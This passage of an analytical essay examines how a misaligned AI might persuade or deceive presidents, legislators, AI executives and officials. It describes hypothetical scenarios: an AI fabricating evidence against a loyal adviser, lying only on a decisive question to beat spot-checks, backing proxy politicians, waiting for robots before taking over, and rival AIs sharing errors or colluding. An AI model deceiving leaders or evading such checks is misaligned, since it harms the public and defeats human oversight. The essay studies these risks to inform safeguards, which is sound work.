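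That leaves orders that are legal but foolish. *Who Checks the President?* (Rasmussen and Kwan, 2026) argues that elected officials, constitutional institutions and the public are responsible for checking contentious policies, not the military. Officers who take that view would be a weak safeguard against a president misled by an AI.

An AI could have more influence over a president before an apparent attack than during one. Missiles launched from Russia could arrive in about 30 minutes, and missiles from submarines in half that time. Some analysts think the president would have less than 10 minutes to decide how to respond, which is too little time for a long conversation with a chatbot. An AI that falsely reported an attack would also contradict the military's own warning systems, and senior officers would be on the emergency call. But if an AI had spent several months convincing the president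 that the enemy was planning to strike, the president might take an ambiguous warning more seriously.

The president could also order a first strike when no attack is under way, since the United States has never ruled out using nuclear weapons first. An AI would then have days or weeks to persuade the president, but so would people who disagreed. Several bills before Congress would restrict first use. One would require the secretary of defense to notify Congress before carrying out a nuclear order if Congress had not declared war. Another proposal would require a second senior official to agree, which would help most if that official did not rely on the same AI as the president.

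### A law that needs a majority

To pass a law that hardly anyone wants, a persuader might have to win over hundreds of legislators. But if a bill is about to fail by 217 votes to 218, persuading one legislator to change sides is enough to pass it. By persuading a few legislators, an AI could tip the vote on a bill that already has wide support, but it couldn't get an outlandish proposal passed.

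Opponents of a law usually have time to respond. Committees and journalists examine the bill, a court may strike the law down, and a later parliament can repeal it. A law that removes these protections is much more dangerous. In March 1933, the German parliament passed the Enabling Act, which let Hitler's government make laws without parliament. But the Nazis had arrested or intimidated many of the act's opponents, so the vote is weak evidence of what persuasion can do.

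An AI could also affect legislation without changing anyone's convictions, because legislators don't always read closely what they vote on. Han (2026) reports in *Lee showed how he uses AI. Trump isn't telling* that Representative Anna Paulina Luna's staff accidentally left text generated by Anthropic's Claude in a summary of an amendment to a defence bill. Although the text was only in the summary, a busy legislator may read nothing else about an amendment.

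### A choice by the head of an AI company

The head of an AI company could order staff to release a dangerous model, relax safety checks or put AI systems in charge of research. Some of these choices are reversible. A company can withdraw a model that runs on its own computers, but it can't recall copies of a model it has published for anyone to download.

The LessWrong essay *slightly super persuasion will do* argues that AI company executives would be unusually easy to persuade, because they tend to expect AI to turn out well and because most people are biased in favour of things they helped to create. This is plausible, but nobody has tested it. They also hear more warnings about deceptive AI than almost anyone else, and some employ researchers to look for it.

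A board can usually dismiss a chief executive, but this may not be a reliable safeguard. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, and he returned within five days, after most of the staff threatened to leave. The episode also shows how much power employees have, so an AI that had persuaded only the chief executive might still fail if enough of the staff refused to cooperate.

Even an AI that controlled a company might not be able to cause a catastrophe straight away. A reader of the essay asked what such an AI would do if it still needed humans to keep civilisation running. Another reader answered that it would convince everyone that AI was safe, speed up the deployment of robots, and take over once the robots could do the work. If so, after persuading the executive, the AI would have to mislead many other people until the robots were built, and anyone who saw through the plan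 could try to stop it.

### Politicians, officers and police who already use AI

AI can already reach powerful people, because many of them consult it. In 2025, Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, said that he often asked ChatGPT and the French chatbot LeChat for a "second opinion", including on whether his government should do the complete opposite of what it was planning. His press secretary said he did not give them sensitive information. Min (2025), in *Sweden's prime minister uses ChatGPT. How else are governments using chatbots?*, also reports that Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, asked ChatGPT why British businesses were slow to adopt AI and which podcasts he should appear on. According to Han, the American senator Tommy Tuberville learns about health programmes from ChatGPT on long drives.

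In October 2026, South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, published an answer from Google's Gemini that supported his view that the heads of investigative agencies should attend cabinet meetings. His office said he had used Gemini to verify legal facts, not to make a decision. Na Kyung-won, an opposition politician, then used Gemini herself and got a warning that one justification for their attendance could threaten the agencies' political neutrality. She accused Lee of wording his question to get the answer he wanted. Both politicians got answers that supported their own side, so the episode is better evidence of AI reinforcing opinions than of AI changing them.

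*How Trump Uses AI Chatbots* (Goddard, 2026) quotes Time's account of a December 2025 meeting at which Donald Trump spent hours questioning Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. He asked how Venezuelans would react if American forces captured their president, Nicolás Maduro. An official who was present said Grok replied that many would probably celebrate. The next month Trump ordered the mission to seize Maduro, and celebrations followed. Officials told Time that Trump came away thinking Grok was ingenious.

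No evidence has emerged that Grok's answer determined the operation, according to The Korea Times' *Does White House ask AI to decide policy?* (2026). Trump was already ordering strikes on Venezuelan boats when he asked Grok. But the story suggests that a chatbot can earn a leader's trust easily. Grok made one prediction that plenty of human analysts could have made, and it appeared to come true.

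Two senior Democrats in Congress have asked the White House to preserve its exchanges with chatbots. If those records become public, they could show whether Trump asked open questions or sought support for decisions he had already made.

Armed forces and police use AI too. In January 2026, the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced that Grok would join Google's AI on the Pentagon's network. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations*, an online essay about AI advisers in government, cites this announcement, along with a senior American general's remark that "Chat and I" had become "really close lately". In Britain, police decided to keep an Israeli football club's fans out of a match partly because of an earlier visit by the club that an AI had invented. The local police chief lost his job over the affair.

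The Democrats' letter also cites allegations that relying too much on AI contributed to an American strike on an Iranian school, which killed more than 100 children. If the allegations are right, trusting AI too much has already contributed to deaths, although nothing suggests that the AI was trying to persuade anyone.

These reports are good evidence of access but much weaker evidence of influence. They also cover only uses that politicians chose to reveal or failed to hide. AlgorithmWatch's *Chatbots & Democratic Decisionmakers*, a set of guidelines for politicians and officials, raises the concern that AI may be influencing decisions without transparency or accountability.

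### Trust earned by good advice

*Powerful misaligned AIs* considers systems far stronger than today's, which outperform people at every task that can be done remotely. It tells the story of a politician whose AI claims that a longtime adviser is secretly undermining them. The politician has come to trust the AI, which once raised concerns about an infrastructure bill. The politician dismissed those concerns, and the state ended up paying $40 million for emergency repairs.

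A remark by the chief of staff, a think tank's report and many emails from constituents now seem to confirm the claim about the adviser, but the same AI has influenced or fabricated much of this evidence. When the politician asks the AI for counterarguments, it offers the weakest ones it can find. Many of the AI's earlier surprising claims turned out to be true, and the politician has no particular reason to doubt this one.

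The essay argues that an AI could get most people to do something slightly crazy, such as distrusting a loyal colleague on false evidence, but not that it could make them believe absolutely anything. Distrusting a colleague would not itself start a war, but it might lead to the removal of someone who would have prevented one.

A record of good advice shows that an adviser is competent, but it may reveal little about their honesty. Suppose an AI lies at random in 2% of its answers. Staff who thoroughly check 200 answers have about a 98% chance of finding at least one lie. But if the AI tells the truth until one decisive question, checking 200 earlier answers will find no lies.

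An AI adviser can also mislead a leader without lying, by choosing what the leader reads. Human advisers have long been able to do this. In April 1945, the new president, Harry Truman, read a memo about the atomic bomb by General Leslie Groves, who directed the project. Groves presented the bomb in the first sentence as a way to win the war sooner and save American lives, and later treated Japan as the settled target. Knight-Boyle argues that Truman's understanding of the project rested on these two assumptions from the start. Some historians conclude that he never really decided to drop the bombs. But he could have stopped the bombings, and it is unclear whether a more balanced memo would have led him to do so.

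An AI that summarises everything a president reads could frame hundreds of choices in this way. It would have less power over a president who also reads newspapers, talks to allies and hears directly from intelligence officers. The essay's scenario is most convincing if those sources depend on the same AI. The scenario assumes that the AI is trying hard to deceive people, that different systems may help one another, and that nobody has taken precautions.

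### Human proxies and many attempts

*slightly super persuasion will do* describes a plan in which an AI backs many ambitious politicians, so it does not need to convince any particular leader. The essay's main evidence is that humans such as Lenin and Napoleon have taken over countries, so a more capable AI should be able to help someone else do it. Lenin failed for years until a war gave him an opportunity, and an AI could also wait for a crisis or help cause one.

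The essay answers the objection that such people were merely lucky by arguing that dictators tend to be unusually open about wanting power and ingenious in pursuing it, a rare combination. It argues that if only luck mattered, dictators would resemble everyone else. This is a reasonable argument that ambition and skill help, but it doesn't show how much. Few people, even ambitious ones, ever try to take over a country, so dictators would be unusually ambitious even if luck decided which of those who tried succeeded.

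An AI that supports many people depends less on luck, because it does not need to know in advance who will succeed. But more people could then expose the plan. An AI that secretly supports a hundred politicians leaves a hundred sets of messages, and one defector could alert the world.

Rivals would also respond, hence the objection that the market for power is mostly efficient. If every campaign has a similar AI, its help may largely cancel out. One commenter on the essay expected power to spread more evenly, because more people could compete for it. But revolutions show that this market sometimes fails, especially in a crisis. The plan is most dangerous if one AI is far ahead of the others, or if rival politicians all take advice from copies of the same system.

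The proxies might not need much persuading. Another commenter imagined a likeable AI that brings together talented people unhappy with the existing order and helps them trust one another. The AI would mainly coordinate them. Like the leaders in the historical cases, they would be getting help with something they already wanted, in their case power.

### Does persuasion have a low skill ceiling?

People on LessWrong disagree about whether much greater skill at persuasion is possible. Some activities have a low skill ceiling, meaning practice and intelligence soon stop helping. Noughts and crosses is the usual example, because two careful players always draw. Chess has a high ceiling, so the best players reliably beat very good ones.

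One sceptic there argues that there is a fairly low limit to how persuasive anyone can become. Skill can go very far mostly where the rules are clear and chance matters little, whereas politics is unpredictable and people resist attempts to manipulate them. Famous politicians rise to power only once or twice, which looks more like being the right person at the right moment than having a skill that works anywhere. Hypnosis works mostly on people who want it to. Beyond a modest level of ability, salespeople succeed mainly by finding the right customers and making many attempts.

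Others reply that some people are far more charismatic than the rest, and that President Lyndon Johnson had extraordinary political talent. General intelligence also correlates with success in almost every field, even among the most successful people. The sceptic partly accepts this, but thinks extra intelligence brings rapidly diminishing returns where outcomes are hard to predict.

The contests between AI and expert persuaders provide some evidence for both sides. As the sceptic would expect, the humans differed little in skill, but the AI's lead shows that they had not reached the limit of persuasion in a typed conversation. But the AI only tied with coached debaters when it wrote at human speed. This suggests that a single short message cannot be very persuasive, and that a fast writer can achieve more over a whole conversation.

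One participant in the forum dispute thought that messages sent to everybody could never be very persuasive, but that an AI could become very persuasive with individuals because it could learn so much about each one. The evidence so far is against this. In the levers study, personal information made chatbots only slightly more persuasive, although they had few details to work with.

Powerful people would not be safe even if persuasive skill had a low ceiling. If salespeople succeed by finding receptive customers and trying often, an AI could do the same with politicians. The plan with many proxies is supposed to work this way, and it depends more on persistence than on exceptional skill. A low ceiling would be much more reassuring if the AI had to persuade one particular leader who was determined to resist.

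### Biased advisers and the temptation to defer

A commenter on *Powerful misaligned AIs* points out that technical advisers often exaggerate threats in their own field or have political leanings, and that politicians trust some of them too much. This has caused problems but has not destroyed democracies. The commenter expects AI advisers to cause similar problems unless events become so complicated that leaders can no longer follow them, even with help from advisers who disagree.

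The essay answers that a human expert usually advises a few people on one subject, and the leader still does most of the thinking. An AI could be both adviser and personal assistant to many leaders at the same time, summarising documents, preparing meetings and deciding which messages seem urgent. A biased general has rivals in other departments with different biases, but an AI used across the government might have the same bias everywhere.

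The commenter partly agreed about very advanced AI, but objected to calling the problem persuasion. The commenter argued that if an AI is right far more often than its users, those users will be tempted to accept its advice on every question of strategy, even when it argues badly. The commenter would rather ask how to build advisers that leaders can safely defer to.

Researchers should measure deference separately from persuasion. A persuasion experiment tests whether an AI can change someone's mind in a conversation, but a leader who defers to the AI may never have had an opinion to change. To study deference, researchers could have officials use an AI for several months, plant a serious error in its advice, and count how many notice. A persuasion score would not predict the result, because people could stop checking the advice of an AI that is not especially persuasive.

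Some deference to an AI is sensible. If it gives better advice than a leader's staff, ignoring it can lead to worse decisions, and a cautious leader may lose ground to a less cautious rival. *Powerful misaligned AIs* gives this pressure as one of the main reasons why distrust won't protect people. But a leader doesn't have to defer equally on every decision. Bad advice about a speech would do little harm, while a decision about war justifies days of checking by people who do not use the AI.

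Joanna Bryson, who studies AI and its governance, writes in *Can a president consult an AI oracle?* (2026) that the more important someone's decisions are, the more they need a network of people around them to hold them to account. She sees no simple way to monitor whether a president is using AI well. Staff can check the sources a chatbot lists, but she warns that these may not be what produced its answer.

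### Rival AI advisers as a check

A leader could ask a second AI to look for errors in the first one's advice. Kristersson's use of two companies' chatbots is a simple version of this. A second AI is cheap and can read as fast as the first, so it could check far more than a human adviser could.

The check prevents a mistake only if the second AI catches the false claim and the leader acts on the warning. Suppose the second AI would normally catch 80% of dangerous false claims, but in 30% of cases it shares the first AI's error and catches nothing. It would then catch 56% overall. If the leader acts on half of its warnings, the check prevents 28% of the mistakes.

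Two systems could share an error because their developers used similar data, or because both relied on the same forged report. They could also cooperate deliberately, though it is unclear whether future AI systems would. Or the second system might never see the false claim, since an AI that only reviews written briefings can't correct something the first one told the leader in a private conversation.

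Even if the two AIs disagree openly, that might not help. *Powerful misaligned AIs* suggests that a leader who sees two AIs contradict each other could become confused, distrust both, or pick a favourite. In South Korea, Lee and Na got conflicting support from the same chatbot, and apparently neither gave way. A leader with two AI advisers can likewise choose the answer they prefer. The check would work better if a human official had to investigate every serious disagreement before the leader could act.

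The essay also recommends that governments avoid giving all their AI systems one large shared memory. Without a shared memory, it would be harder for an AI that misleads one official to give that official's colleagues matching evidence. But shared memory is useful for ordinary work, so departments will be under pressure to adopt it.

### Where the two routes overlap

An AI adviser could persuade a leader even if the public doesn't use AI, but the leader would have to keep consulting it and take its answers seriously. Human advisers and security officials can delay that for years, although a leader can ignore them and use AI on a phone.

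When an AI assistant is popular with the public, powerful people are probably more likely to use it too. Politicians tend to use the same products as everyone else, and their staff use at work what they already use at home. A developer whose assistant has hundreds of millions of users can therefore expect some of them to be ministers and generals. A slant in the assistant's answers could then shift public opinion slightly and also affect a few decisions that leaders make in private, without anyone having chosen a target.

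The story of the politician and the longtime adviser involves both mass exposure and the persuasion of a key person. The AI talks to the politician directly, but its lie is convincing partly because the AI has also influenced the staff, a think tank and constituents. If the politician were the only one using AI, the chief of staff would be more likely to contradict it. Widespread use leaves fewer people who could independently check what the AI says.

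Mass exposure and the persuasion of key people are most separate inside an AI company. Its staff normally use a new model before the public does, so the model could mislead the chief executive while almost nobody outside the company knew it existed. Journalists and rival companies would have had no chance to find its faults, so the company's employees would be the main safeguard.
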